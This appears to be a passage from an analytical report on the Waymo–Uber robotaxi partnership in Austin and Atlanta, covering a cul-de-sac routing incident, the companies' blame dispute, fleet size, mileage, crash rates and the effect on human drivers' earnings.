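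The residents worried mainly about safety, mentioning pets, small animals and children getting on the bus in the morning. One said the street didn't feel safe with that much traffic. None of the reports mentions an injury or a collision. The residents had contacted Waymo but said they got no answer, so they went to their city council member, other representatives and the Georgia Department of Transportation. One asked that the cars stay on main roads unless they were picking somebody up.

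Waymo told WSB-TV that it had "already addressed this routing behavior" but didn't explain what it had changed. According to the Italian motoring site ClubAlfa, Waymo said its cars should now return to those streets only when someone there requests a ride, which is close to what the neighbour had asked for.

There is little independent evidence that the fix worked. WSB-TV's crew saw only one Waymo circling the area, with a person in the driver's seat, but the crew was there in mid-morning, after the hour when residents had seen the crowds of cars. Press accounts of the companies' dispute in July are better evidence. They placed the incident in May and didn't mention a repeat, though both companies were airing complaints about each other at the time.

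### Where to wait, which way to go and how to drive

Waymo described the problem as one of "routing", and most reporters adopted the word. It could refer to deciding where a car waits or which route it takes, and different companies may make those two decisions.

Waymo told Stimson (2026), in *Waymo driverless cars overrun Atlanta neighborhood*, that it stages cars in parts of the city where people often hail them. Staging is useful because the service gives priority to requests near a free car. But Battleview Drive looks like a bad place to stage cars. ClubAlfa puts the street near the northern edge of the service area, and a car waiting at the edge can pick up riders on only one side of it. There may have been a busier spot nearby, and the cars may have been instructed to wait in the area without being given an exact place.

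Even if Uber sent a car to wait on a suitable main road half a mile away, the car could still use Battleview Drive to turn round on the way. This would explain why the cars kept leaving, since a car told to wait there should have parked. It would also explain why neighbours saw the same thing in other cul-de-sacs.

Other explanations also fit the videos. The cars may have reached their assigned place, been unable to stop there legally and circled back. In that case the circling would have come from the Waymo Driver, though Uber might have chosen a poor spot. Or the dispatch software may have given each car a new destination just as it arrived, in which case the Waymo Driver would have been correctly following pointless instructions.

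Waymo has at least some part in choosing routes. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo responds to criticism over vehicles stopped on Atlanta roads* reports that, after people posted videos of the stationary cars, a spokesperson gave several possible reasons. One was that the car was checking with Waymo's fleet response team whether its route was still feasible. The article wasn't about Battleview Drive, but it shows that Waymo's staff can become involved after a car has set off, whoever chose the destination.

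No one has disputed that the Waymo Driver controls how a car steers, gives way and turns round, so Waymo was at least partly responsible for the eight stuck cars. Someone else may have sent them up the street, but the Waymo Driver couldn't promptly get them out. Human drivers could have got out and moved the sign, though eight of them blocked at the end of a narrow street might also have needed a few minutes.

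### Whose mistake it was

Waymo mentioned no other company in its statement to WSB-TV. Its statement to FOX 5 Atlanta and Fox News was almost identical, except that Waymo now said it had "worked with our fleet partner" to address the problem.

It didn't name the partner. In the industry, the phrase often means a depot operator, and AV Fleet Tech uses it for Avomo. Uber is more likely, because it had agreed to manage and dispatch the fleet, and descriptions of Avomo's work don't suggest that Avomo chooses where cars go. FOX 5 Atlanta also wrote that Waymo was working with its "rideshare partners" to prevent a repeat, and ClubAlfa reported that Waymo had mentioned Uber by name.

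The accusation became explicit in July, when unnamed sources blamed Uber in the Financial Times. CleanTechnica (2026) quoted another outlet's sharper version, in which sources attributed the failure to "Uber's dispatch, not Waymo's driving software". That version probably comes from the same people rather than independent sources.

Uber doesn't seem to have answered the charge in public. Its position is known from The Next Web's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, which lists the circling cars among Uber's complaints about safety and about Waymo not being forthcoming about incidents. The summary also notes that Waymo blamed Uber's routing. It would be odd for Uber to complain about an incident it knew it had caused, so perhaps it disagreed about the cause or objected to how Waymo had handled the matter.

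Uber probably sent the cars to that part of Atlanta. The agreement made Uber responsible for dispatch, and Waymo had pointed to a partner in May, before the dispute became public. It is much less certain that Uber chose the route up Battleview Drive, and there is no evidence that it controlled what the cars did there. The people who blamed Uber in July were anonymous, and Waymo stood to benefit from their account.

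The companies could settle the question with their own records, which neither has released. Each instruction to an empty car must have included a destination and a time, and Waymo should be able to reconstruct each car's planned path. If the destinations were on Battleview Drive, the fault began with whoever set them; otherwise, it began with the route.

Waymo could have done more even if Uber's instructions were wrong. If Uber had sent a human driver up the same dead end four times in an hour, the driver would have given up or phoned someone. Waymo's cars kept returning, for a couple of weeks according to residents. Either company could have written software to flag any empty car entering the same street for the third time in an hour, which would have caught the problem on the first morning.

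The division of work may also have slowed the response. Residents complained to Waymo, but if Uber controlled the part that needed fixing, Waymo had to recognise the problem as Uber's and pass it on before anyone could act. No public record shows when Waymo first told Uber, so it is impossible to say how much of the delay came from the hand-over and how much from nobody reading the complaints.

### The complaint about dirty cars

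Waymo has also complained that the cars in Austin and Atlanta aren't clean enough. This became public on 24 July 2026, when Reuters and others summarised the Financial Times's report. The summaries don't specify whether the dirt was inside or outside the cars, how often Waymo found it, or whether one city was worse than the other. They include no reply from Uber on this point.

The little evidence from passengers suggests otherwise. Lee Rogers, a legally blind Atlanta resident who has long relied on ride-hailing, told Atlanta magazine that she had come to prefer Waymo, partly because the cars were cleaner. But she was comparing them with human drivers' cars, while Waymo was probably comparing them with its own cars in other cities, so both could be right. The average rating of 4.9 stars that Uber published for Austin in June 2025 doesn't help much either, because it covers the whole trip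 and is more than a year older than the complaint.

The complaint is easy to believe, because a robotaxi is harder to keep clean than a car with a driver. A human driver usually notices a spilled drink and can wipe it up in a minute. In a robotaxi, the next passenger may be the first to find it, unless Waymo's staff see it through the cameras. Either way, the car then has to go to the depot just to be wiped with a cloth. If the round trip takes an hour and a half, the car might miss three fares.

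Taking a car off the road for cleaning is most expensive on a busy weekend night, which is also when passengers are most likely to make a mess. Whoever loses those fares has a reason to leave a slightly dirty car in service until morning. Uber loses its share and may also have to pay for the extra cleaning. Waymo loses fares too, but its name is on the car, and a passenger who sits in something sticky will probably remember it as a dirty Waymo.

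Waymo should be able to prove its complaint if it is true, since it already uses cameras inside the cars to check whether they are clean. It could compare how often its staff find a mess in Atlanta and in Phoenix, where it runs the service without Uber. It hasn't published these figures, and the only public evidence for the complaint is still what unnamed people told the Financial Times.

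## Austin: fleet size and ridership

The service has run longer in Austin than in Atlanta and has more cars there, so Austin offers the best evidence of how much people use it. Waymo publishes its mileage and crash figures for the city, but most other numbers come from executives' remarks and outside estimates.

### From early riders to the public launch

Waymo began limited operation in Austin in 2024, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of its own study. Waymo's undated sign-up page for an interest list, *Austin vibes, meet autonomous rides*, described a 24-hour service on the Waymo One app across 37 square miles, from Hyde Park through Downtown to Montopolis.

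When Uber opened the service to the public on 4 March 2025, it announced the same 37-square-mile area and named the same three neighbourhoods. Uber therefore seems to have launched in an area that Waymo had already tested with its own riders. Those early riders could no longer book a Waymo directly.

The companies launched with around 100 cars, Dara Khosrowshahi told investors two months later in Uber's *Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

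### Cars and square miles

The service area grew before the fleet did. In July 2025 Waymo and Uber more than doubled the area, extending it to The Domain, a shopping and office district in the north, and McKinney Falls State Park in the south, according to Axios' *Waymo expands Austin service area* (2025). The fleet was still only "more than 100" cars in September, according to Molla's *Uber says it’s doing better in markets where it has autonomous vehicles*. Most of the growth in cars came over the following winter. By April 2026, when Axios published the interview *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026), the companies had kept their 2024 promise of a fleet in the hundreds. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) reproduces a Bloomberg table from September 2026 in which Austin has Waymo's fourth-largest fleet, after San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

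| Date | Cars in Austin | Service area (square miles) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 100 | 37 | Uber for the cars, Uber for the area |
| 17 July 2025 | More than 100 | 90 | Axios |
| September 2025 | More than 100 | Not given | Molla |
| April 2026 | 300 | 130 | Axios |
| 1 September 2026 | More than 300 | 150 | Herger |

Over these 18 months the service area grew fourfold and the fleet about threefold, so the cars are spread more thinly than at launch. There were about 2.7 cars per square mile in March 2025, just over one after the July expansion, and about two in September 2026. If half the cars were free and scattered at random, the average distance from a rider to the nearest free Waymo would have been about 0.4 miles at launch, 0.7 miles in July 2025 and 0.5 miles in September 2026. The July expansion let many more people use the service but probably made it harder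 for people who already had access to get a Waymo.

The larger area doesn't yet include the airport. Shweta Shrivastava, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Axios in April 2026 that Waymo was testing its cars on Austin's freeways and at the airport with a specialist behind the wheel. She gave no date for opening either to riders.

State records provide a check on the size of Waymo's fleet, but only for Texas as a whole. A 2025 state law requires companies to get authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially. The requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026, and authorised companies maintain a list of their active vehicles, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. On that day Waymo had 577 vehicles on the list and Tesla had 42, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed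 by Waymo’s* (2026). By 1 September Waymo had 736, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry*, a third-party copy of the state's records. Of these, 631 were Jaguar I-PACEs, the model that Uber's riders in Austin were promised, and the rest were a newer vehicle made by Zeekr.

Dnistran (2026) points out in *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It’s Nowhere Near That* that the state doesn't show which cities the cars work in. The Bloomberg table lists 100 cars in Dallas, more than 50 in Houston and "dozens" in San Antonio. The lowest numbers that fit those descriptions add up to about 175 of the 736, which leaves at most about 560 for Austin. The true figure is probably much closer to 300. Waymo may have registered cars that it was still testing or hadn't yet put into service, and it had reason to build up its fleets in Dallas and Houston, where it opened its app to everyone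 that August.

### The estimate that Waymo made a fifth of Uber's rides

YipitData, a market research company, estimated that Waymos provided about 20% of Uber's rides in Austin in the last week of March 2025, less than a month after the launch. It also estimated that Waymo gave over 80% more rides in its first 27 days in Austin than in the same period after its San Francisco launch.

Both estimates are based on customers' email receipts, according to a Bloomberg passage reproduced by Human Progress. Uber sends a receipt for every ride, so receipts are good evidence that a trip took place. But YipitData sees only the receipts of people in its panel, who may differ from other riders. For example, people who let a research company read their email might be keener than most to try a driverless car.

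The panel may have included few riders in any one city. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026), a later analysis of Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix, included only 268 Waymo adopters in total, and YipitData warned that they were unusually heavy early users. If, for example, the panel recorded 400 Uber rides in Austin in the last week of March 2025, chance alone could move a 20% share by about four percentage points either way, and by more if a few enthusiasts took many of the Waymo trips.

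It is also unclear which rides the 20% is a share of. *Waymo robotaxis claimed 20% of all Austin Uber rides in March* (Burnett, 2025) and Government Technology both took it to mean all Uber rides in Austin. But Waymo's roughly 100 cars then served only a small part of the city, so a fifth of all rides would be a remarkable share.

Uber's figures suggest that robotaxis provided less than 20% of its rides across the whole city. In May 2025 Uber was providing autonomous trips at a rate of 1.5 million a year, or about 4,100 a day, across all its robotaxi partners, according to Mexico Business News' *Uber’s 1Q25 Earnings Miss, But Trip Volume Soars 18% YoY* (2025). Even if all those trips were in Austin, a 20% share would mean that Uber sold only about 20,500 rides a day there. In a metropolitan area of roughly 2.5 million people, that would be one Uber ride per resident every four months. Some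 of the 4,100 trips were in other cities, including Phoenix, so the implied total for Austin is even lower.

The later growth of the fleet makes the broad interpretation harder to believe. If 100 cars took a fifth of all Uber rides in Austin, 300 equally busy cars would take about 40%, even if Uber's total rides had grown by half. An executive would surely have mentioned that to investors. The estimate makes more sense as a share of the rides that began and ended inside the service area. YipitData could evidently separate those out, because the San Francisco comparison refers to rides in Waymo's "operating zone".

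The 80% figure compares two very different launches. Waymo was at an earlier stage of development when it started in San Francisco, as CleanTechnica (2025) notes, and by 2025 many more people had heard of its cars. The figure also doesn't adjust for fleet size. If Waymo had 80% more cars in Austin than in San Francisco, the average car would have been no busier.

Bloomberg also noted that riders in Austin used Uber, while riders in San Francisco used Waymo's own app. Access to Uber's customers very likely helped, since Waymo didn't have to persuade them to download another app. But the comparison can't show how much, because the technology, public familiarity with it and perhaps the fleet had also changed. A better test would compare Austin with a city that Waymo entered alone at about the same time with a similar number of cars.

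### "Busier than 99% of drivers"

In May 2025, Khosrowshahi told investors that the average Waymo in Austin completed more trips per day than 99% of the city's drivers. In August, in Uber's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he said the same of Austin and of Atlanta, where the service was then six weeks old.

The claim is probably true, but it is less impressive than it sounds, because a Waymo can work day and night apart from its visits to the depot, while many Uber drivers work for only a few hours. The table compares an imaginary Waymo with two imaginary drivers and assumes that every trip lasts 15 minutes.

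| Hypothetical day | Waymo | Part-time driver | Full-time driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours available | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Completed trips | 24 | 8 | 18 |
| Trips per available hour | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Hours with a passenger | 6 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 45% |

The Waymo makes three times as many trips as the part-time driver but is idle or driving empty for a much larger share of its day. It is the busiest of the three by trips per vehicle per day, which Khosrowshahi called "utilization", but the least busy by trips per hour or by the share of available time that Uber fills. Khosrowshahi's figures don't measure that share.

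Real Waymos may well do better per hour than the car in this example, which shows only that a car could complete more trips per day than nearly every driver while spending most of its time without a passenger. Robotaxis have the advantage of working all day because they have no driver, so Waymo's cars have the same advantage on Waymo's own app.

Waymo's trips in Austin are also probably shorter than average, because the cars can't leave the service area. A 45-minute drive to a distant suburb counts as one trip for a human driver, while a Waymo could make two or three short trips in the same time.

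The claim does show that the cars had plenty of customers, because enough people accepted a driverless ride to keep the average car busy well beyond a normal driver's day.

High utilisation in a small fleet is weak evidence of demand for a larger one. With around 100 cars in the middle of a large city, Uber could give each car the requests that suited it best. The next hundred cars would have to take requests that were further away or came at quieter times. Khosrowshahi said in May that Uber wanted to keep utilisation high as the fleet grew, and that extra trips for Uber were not yet "necessarily" a goal in Austin. If Uber and Waymo add cars only when the existing ones are very busy, the cars will stay busy whether total demand is modest or large.

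A count of trips also doesn't include the cost of making them. Suppose that a Waymo costs $250 a day to own and run, including the depot, remote staff and depreciation, and that each trip brings in $10. The car would lose $10 a day at 24 trips, which is more than almost any human driver completes, and make a profit of $10 at 26. Uber and Waymo would have to divide that profit, so the car might need several more trips a day before the arrangement was worthwhile for both companies.

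In August 2025, Uber was still trying to establish how much a robotaxi could earn in a day. Khosrowshahi told investors that outside finance for robotaxis would follow once Uber could "prove out the revenue model". Later that year, Molla described Uber's autonomous business as unprofitable. An analyst on the August call asked for an updated count of autonomous rides, or another measure of how much Uber's customers used the Waymos. Khosrowshahi answered with the 99% claim and gave no count.

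### Miles driven and a rough count of trips

Waymo's mileage gives a better idea of how much the cars are used. The company publishes "rider-only" miles, which are miles driven with no human driver in the car, including empty trips between passengers. Waymo reported a total of 10.7 million of these miles in Austin by the end of December 2025 and 21.1 million by the end of June 2026. The cars covered almost as much distance in those six months as in all the time before.

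That works out at about 57,000 miles a day, or 190 per car if the fleet averaged 300. Dividing mileage for the same six months by the fleet sizes in the Bloomberg table gives about 130 miles per car per day in the San Francisco Bay Area, 180 in Los Angeles and 260 in Phoenix. These figures are crude, because the table dates from September and most of its fleet sizes are minimums. San Francisco's low figure could also reflect slow traffic and short trips in a dense city. Still, the cars in Austin seem to drive about as much as those Waymo runs through its own app. That is a reason to doubt that Uber leaves them idle, but it isn't evidence that Uber keeps them busier than Waymo would.

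Mileage can also give a rough estimate of trips. Shrivastava told Axios that by December 2025 Waymo had completed 20 million paid trips across all its cities. She put its driverless mileage at 200 million, while the four cities in Waymo's published data had 170.7 million by then. The company therefore drove between 8.5 and 10 miles for each paid trip, counting empty miles. At the same ratio, the Austin cars made about 5,700 to 6,700 trips a day in the first half of 2026, or 19 to 22 per car. The weekly total was 40,000 to 47,000.

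The actual number could fall outside this range, since the ratio includes years of early driving in other cities when Waymo had few customers. If the cars in Austin covered only seven miles per trip, for example, they would have made about 57,000 trips a week. Waymo was making more than half a million trips a week in April 2026, so based on the original range, Austin probably accounted for a little under a tenth of them.

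Neither company has published the number of trips in Austin, the number per car or Waymo's share of Uber's rides there. They also haven't published how many hours a day the cars are available, how many miles they drive empty, how long riders wait, how often people decline a Waymo, or what a trip earns and costs. Some of these figures would show whether Uber's customers raise utilisation, which was Khosrowshahi's main argument for the arrangement. State records can't supply the missing figures, because the Texas DMV's listed requirements for authorisation don't include reporting trips or miles.

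### Crash rates

Waymo compares its crashes in Austin with those of human drivers. It added detailed figures for the city in December 2025, as CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reported. On 24 September 2026, it announced an update covering driving to the end of June.

| Type of crash in Austin | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Approximate number of Waymo crashes | Number expected of human drivers over the same distance |
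|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.52 | 3.25 | 11 | 68 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.24 | 2.32 | 5 | 49 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.95 | 1 | 41 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0 | 3.6 |

The last two columns are Waymo's rates multiplied by the 21.1 million miles. The reductions in injury and airbag crashes are far too large to be luck. The result for serious injuries is less certain because such crashes are rare. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, there would be about a 3% chance of no serious-injury crashes over this distance, and about a 13% chance of one or fewer.

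Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, using the reports that federal rules require it to file. It takes the figures for human drivers from police records for the same area and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so those are probably too low.

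The human average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars. An Uber customer in Austin gets either a Waymo or an Uber driver, who might well be safer than that average. Waymo says public data isn't good enough to compare its cars with ride-hailing drivers. An Uber driver would have to be about six times safer than the average to match Waymo's injury rate in Austin, which seems unlikely. Still, Waymo's advantage for an Uber customer could be smaller than the table suggests.

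The IIHS study has the only less favourable result for Austin. Its researchers counted crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers across four cities, but 4% more in Austin. The institute notes that the Austin sample was relatively small. All of it came from before the Uber launch, when Waymo had only begun limited operation there, and the study also included less serious crashes than Waymo's comparison does. The result is a reason to be cautious about Waymo's first months in Austin, but the later figures cover many more miles and are better evidence about the cars that Uber's customers ride in.

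Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision, such as a Waymo illegally passing a stopped school bus.

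## Atlanta: expansion and the effect on human drivers

The Atlanta service opened on 24 June 2025, almost four months after Austin's. Its first service area covered 65 square miles, nearly twice Austin's original 37, but Atlanta had fewer cars. As of September 2025, Waymo had "dozens" there and more than 100 in Austin, according to Molla.

### Cars, miles and trips

A year later Atlanta had more than 200 cars and a service area of more than 100 square miles, according to the Uber figures that Herger reproduces. Cook (2026), in *Waymo’s First Year in Atlanta Draws Riders, Concerns From Drivers*, still gave the area as 65 square miles that August, covering downtown, Buckhead and the northern suburbs. The 65-square-mile figure is probably from the launch, and Uber's is more likely to be current.

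Austin's cars became more thinly spread as its service area grew, but Atlanta's probably became more concentrated. Sixty cars in Atlanta's original area would have been just under one per square mile. Two hundred cars in 100 square miles are two per square mile, about the same as in Austin.

On 1 September, Miami had more than 200 Waymo cars in 100 square miles, almost the same as Atlanta. Waymo opened the Miami service later and sells rides there through its own app, so it built a similar fleet in less time without Uber. It may have favoured the city where it keeps the whole fare, or it may have had more cars to send out by then. Both cities are a small part of Waymo's business. The company had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), so about one in twenty was in Atlanta.

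Waymo's cars had driven more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a human driver by the end of March 2026, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). If nearly all of those miles came after the launch, the fleet averaged about 19,000 miles a day. That would be 190 miles a day per car for a fleet of 100, the same as in Austin, or 240 for a fleet of 80.

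Neither company appears to have published a trip count for Atlanta. At Waymo's average across its cities of 8.5 to 10 miles per paid trip, the cars would have made 540,000 to 640,000 trips by the end of March, or about 2,000 a day. They probably make two or three times as many a day now. Khosrowshahi told investors in August 2026 that robotaxis on Uber often make from the mid-20s to the low 30s of trips a day each, according to Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He was describing Uber's partners in general, and the mileage suggests a slightly lower figure for Waymo. At 20 to 30 trips each, 200 cars would make 4,000 to 6,000 trips a day.

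There doesn't seem to be a published crash rate for Atlanta either, although 5.4 million miles is already enough for one to be useful. At the rates Waymo gives for Austin, human drivers would have had about 18 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars about three. Human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one crash causing serious injury or death, so it would mean little if Waymo's cars had none.

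### Uber's claim of faster growth

A rider who accepts a Waymo in Atlanta would usually have otherwise taken a human driver at the same price. The cars therefore take work from drivers unless they also attract enough new trips to replace the lost work.

Uber's main evidence that robotaxis attract new trips comes from its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 4 November. When an analyst asked how the robotaxis were affecting demand and prices, Khosrowshahi replied that Uber was growing more than twice as fast in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta as in the rest of the country. He added that it was too soon to tell whether the robotaxis were causing the faster growth.

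Khosrowshahi didn't give the growth rates or say whether he meant trips or money. His figure presumably includes the Waymo trips themselves, so it is a poor guide to how much work human drivers have. If Uber's riders took 100 trips before the robotaxis arrived and 111 afterwards, including 20 in Waymos, Uber would have grown by 11%, but its human drivers would be making 91 trips, 9% fewer than before. The example uses the 11% rise that YipitData found in total ride-hailing trips among its small panel of Uber riders who took up Waymo in California and Phoenix.

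Phoenix is the weakest part of the claim. Uber had just over a dozen Waymos there, making perhaps 200 trips a day, far too few to speed up its growth in a metropolitan area of about five million people. Waymo also had more than 400 cars in Phoenix, most of them competing with Uber through Waymo's own app. If Uber still grew quickly there, something else was probably increasing demand.

The same is probably true of Atlanta, where the quarter Khosrowshahi described was the first full one with Waymos. Sixty cars making 25 trips each would have provided 1,500 trips a day. Uber doesn't publish its total for the city, but if it was 100,000 rides a day, or one for each resident of the metropolitan area every two months, the Waymo trips would have added only 1.5 percentage points to Uber's growth even if all of them were new. The cars could have had a larger effect by attracting people to the app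 who then took human-driven rides, but there is no public evidence of this.

Some of the early demand may also have come from curiosity. Ashwini Anburajan, the chief executive of Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, told Molla that people were willing to pay more for driverless rides partly because of their novelty. She also thought the rides were better, which would be a more lasting reason.

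Uber's growth in cities with robotaxis may have other causes, as California shows. In the second quarter of 2026, Uber's trips in Los Angeles and San Francisco grew considerably faster than in the rest of the country. Those cities have Waymo's two largest fleets, but they are also among the places where Uber's prices fell most, according to Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), as the company used savings on insurance to lower fares. Uber's business was also growing about one and a half times as fast in suburbs and other sparsely populated places as in dense ones, which could raise the figures for a sprawling city like Atlanta even if Waymo had no effect.

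In the same remarks, Uber said there was strong evidence that robotaxis were likely to enlarge the whole ride-hailing market. It also said its share of that market had risen over the past year in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix. That increase is good evidence that Uber can survive alongside Waymo's app, but weak evidence of how much each driver earns.

### Driver earnings in Austin and Atlanta

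Khosrowshahi said on the November 2025 call that driver earnings were healthy in all three cities. His claim that hourly earnings had "outpaced the rest of the US" was about Austin alone, although Molla reported it as covering all three. He gave no dollar figure and didn't say whether hours included all the time a driver was logged in or only time on trips.

He later said on a podcast that drivers using Uber in Austin and Atlanta were "making more money", according to Axios. In June 2026 he told Fast Company that Uber was recruiting fewer human drivers in the two cities, partly to protect drivers' earnings.

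The slower recruitment affects how to interpret his claim about pay. With fewer new drivers, each existing driver gets a larger share of the remaining trips, so average earnings could hold steady or rise while robotaxis take over more of the work. Average pay also excludes people who would otherwise have started driving for Uber, and they would bear some of the loss.

Uber was more cautious in the answers it published for drivers in July 2026. On whether the Waymos would affect trip requests or earnings, it wrote that overall demand might increase and that earnings would always vary with factors including the number of drivers and autonomous vehicles on the road. It added that drivers outside the service area "shouldn't see an impact to trip requests". That may be too optimistic, since drivers who find less work in Midtown can move to the suburbs and compete for trips there.

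### The drivers' evidence

Atlanta's drivers began protesting about a year after the launch. On 8 July 2026, *Uber drivers in Atlanta report earnings slashed in half* (Dukes, 2026) reported their complaints that their earnings had fallen steeply since Waymo arrived. Drivers also rallied in Historic Fourth Ward Park that summer and circulated a petition to regulate Waymo's cars.

One of them, Bhupendra Chouhan, told WSB-TV that his income had fallen by 40% since 2020. Waymo didn't open in Atlanta until 2025, so it can't have caused any of the decline before then. Chouhan also said he was getting fewer rides and earning less per mile. Robotaxis could directly cause the drop in rides. His income per mile depends on what Uber pays drivers, though having robotaxis available might make it easier for Uber to pay less.

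On 26 August, Liza Ramsey of the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union took the complaint to members of the city council. The union said drivers had reported lower pay, longer waits between rides and fewer fares since the Waymos arrived, according to Axios. The group appears to be an association of independent contractors without formal bargaining rights, despite its name. Massachusetts drivers became the first in the country to certify a ride-hailing union that May, Willingham (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

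The union has no combined data on its members' incomes. Ramsey told Axios that members share anecdotes and screenshots of their earnings in a WhatsApp group, and acknowledged that higher costs for fuel, insurance and maintenance could also have played a part. These anecdotes and screenshots are not a statistical sample. Drivers have more reason to post a screenshot after a bad week than after a good one, and a screenshot of one week doesn't show what the driver earned before June 2025.

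Drivers' reports are useful because drivers know when they are waiting longer for a ride, and they would notice a change in one neighbourhood well before it affected a citywide average. But the reports can't establish how many drivers have lost income, how much they have lost or how much of the loss is due to Waymo.

The union asked for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for training and grants for drivers who lose work. It also wanted limits on the number of robotaxis, more data reporting and a ban on airport pickups. Waymo doesn't yet serve Atlanta's airport, so the ban would protect work that human drivers still have.

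Uber told Axios that it favoured a managed system with both human drivers and robotaxis, and supported a plan to help displaced workers. Waymo argues that robotaxis will create new kinds of jobs and has offered to create a $20 million fund for displaced drivers. It is unclear whether the fund would be for Atlanta alone. At 4,000 to 6,000 trips a day, the union's fee would raise about $0.7 million to $2.2 million a year, so Waymo's offer is worth at least nine years of the fee at the present fleet size. Unlike a fixed fund, the fee would raise more money as the fleet grew.

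Some riders also worry about drivers' jobs. Mike Heffernan, who had tried a Waymo, told Cook that he would rather have a human driver and pay that person. He can do so by declining the Waymo in Uber's app. But the fare is the same either way, so human drivers can't use lower prices to win back riders who don't share his concern.

### How hourly pay can rise while income falls

Khosrowshahi and the drivers could both be right. If Uber uses human drivers mainly to meet peak demand, as he has argued a hybrid network should, drivers will mostly lose trips at quiet times. Some will stop working those hours and work only the busy ones, which pay better.

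The table shows a hypothetical driver whose pay at quiet times falls by a quarter. The driver gives up most of those hours but keeps working the same busy hours.

| Hypothetical week | Before robotaxis | After robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours worked | 25 | 10 |
| Earnings per quiet hour | $16 | $12 |
| Busy hours worked | 15 | 15 |
| Earnings per busy hour | $28 | $28 |
| Total earnings | $820 | $540 |
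| Average earnings per hour | $20.50 | $21.60 |

The driver's average hourly earnings rise by 5%, while weekly income falls by 34%. The driver also has 15 more free hours, which have some value, especially to someone with other work. But a driver who relies on Uber for a full week's income is clearly worse off.

This is only an illustration, and there is no public evidence that drivers in either city have changed their hours this way. But it shows why Uber would need to publish drivers' total earnings and hours, as well as their hourly pay, to answer the complaint.

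### How large the effect could be

If an ordinary full-time driver makes 18 trips a day, as in the earlier Austin example, 4,000 to 6,000 Waymo trips would replace a day's work for about 220 to 330 drivers. This is a rough upper limit because it assumes that every Waymo passenger would otherwise have ridden with a human driver.

If Uber sells 100,000 rides a day in and around Atlanta, the Waymos provide 4% to 6% of them. A loss of that size can't explain a typical driver's earnings falling by half. Drivers who work mainly inside the service area could be losing more. If 30,000 of the 100,000 rides begin and end there, the Waymos provide 13% to 20% of those rides.

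The effect on a driver's profit can be even larger, because many of the costs of a car don't fall with the number of trips. A driver who earns $1,000 a week and spends $500 on the car keeps $500. If earnings fall by 20% and costs stay the same, the driver keeps $300, which is 40% less, though in practice the drop would be slightly smaller because fewer trips use less fuel. Waymo could account for large losses among some drivers in central Atlanta, but a 40% or 50% fall across the city must also have had other causes.

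Robotaxis make up a much smaller part of Uber's business as a whole. On 5 August 2026, Khosrowshahi told investors that autonomous vehicles were making "hundreds of thousands" of trips a week, compared with about 300 million for Uber. He put their share at less than 0.5% of Uber's trips, according to Uber. The share was probably well below 0.5%, which would be 1.5 million trips a week.

He may also have been counting trips that weren't sold through Uber. Waymo alone was making more than 500,000 trips a week, most through its own app. At 20 to 30 trips per car per day, the roughly 500 Waymos in Austin and Atlanta would make 70,000 to 105,000 trips a week, or about 0.03% of Uber's total. That total includes deliveries, so robotaxis have a somewhat larger share of Uber's passenger rides.

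Khosrowshahi gave the 0.5% figure when asked about Uber's relationship with Waymo, after saying that Uber didn't want to depend on one partner. The figure is reassuring for Uber's shareholders, who own a business in dozens of countries. But it is a share of Uber's trips worldwide, so it doesn't measure how much competition a driver in Midtown Atlanta faces from nearby Waymos.

The effect could also grow quickly. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, five times as many as in October 2026, according to DiMauro. If Atlanta kept its present share of the fleet, it would have about 1,000 Waymos making 20,000 to 30,000 trips a day, which is a fifth or more of the hypothetical 100,000 rides unless the market grew too. An Uber driver at the Atlanta protests told Cook that Waymos could replace all drivers within the next few years, because the cars don't need sleep or bathroom breaks.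 The planned expansion wouldn't be enough to replace all drivers by the end of 2027, but it would make the effect on them much easier to measure.

### A comparison that could settle it

Uber could better test the effect of robotaxis on drivers' earnings by using the expansions of the service area. When Waymo adds a neighbourhood, Uber could compare the change in drivers' earnings there with the change in a similar neighbourhood that Waymo doesn't yet serve. Comparing Atlanta with the rest of the US, or drivers' incomes before and after the launch, leaves too many other explanations for any difference.

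Suppose earnings per logged-in hour fall from $20 to $19 in the neighbourhood that gets Waymos and rise from $18 to $19 in the other one. If both would otherwise have followed the same trend, the Waymos reduced earnings by $2 an hour. A before-and-after comparison would show a loss of only $1, because it would leave out the general rise in pay.

The researchers would have to follow the same drivers over time and count all their logged-in hours, including time spent waiting for a request. They would also need each driver's total income and costs, and the number of people who started or stopped driving. Many drivers also use Lyft, so Uber's records alone wouldn't show their whole income.

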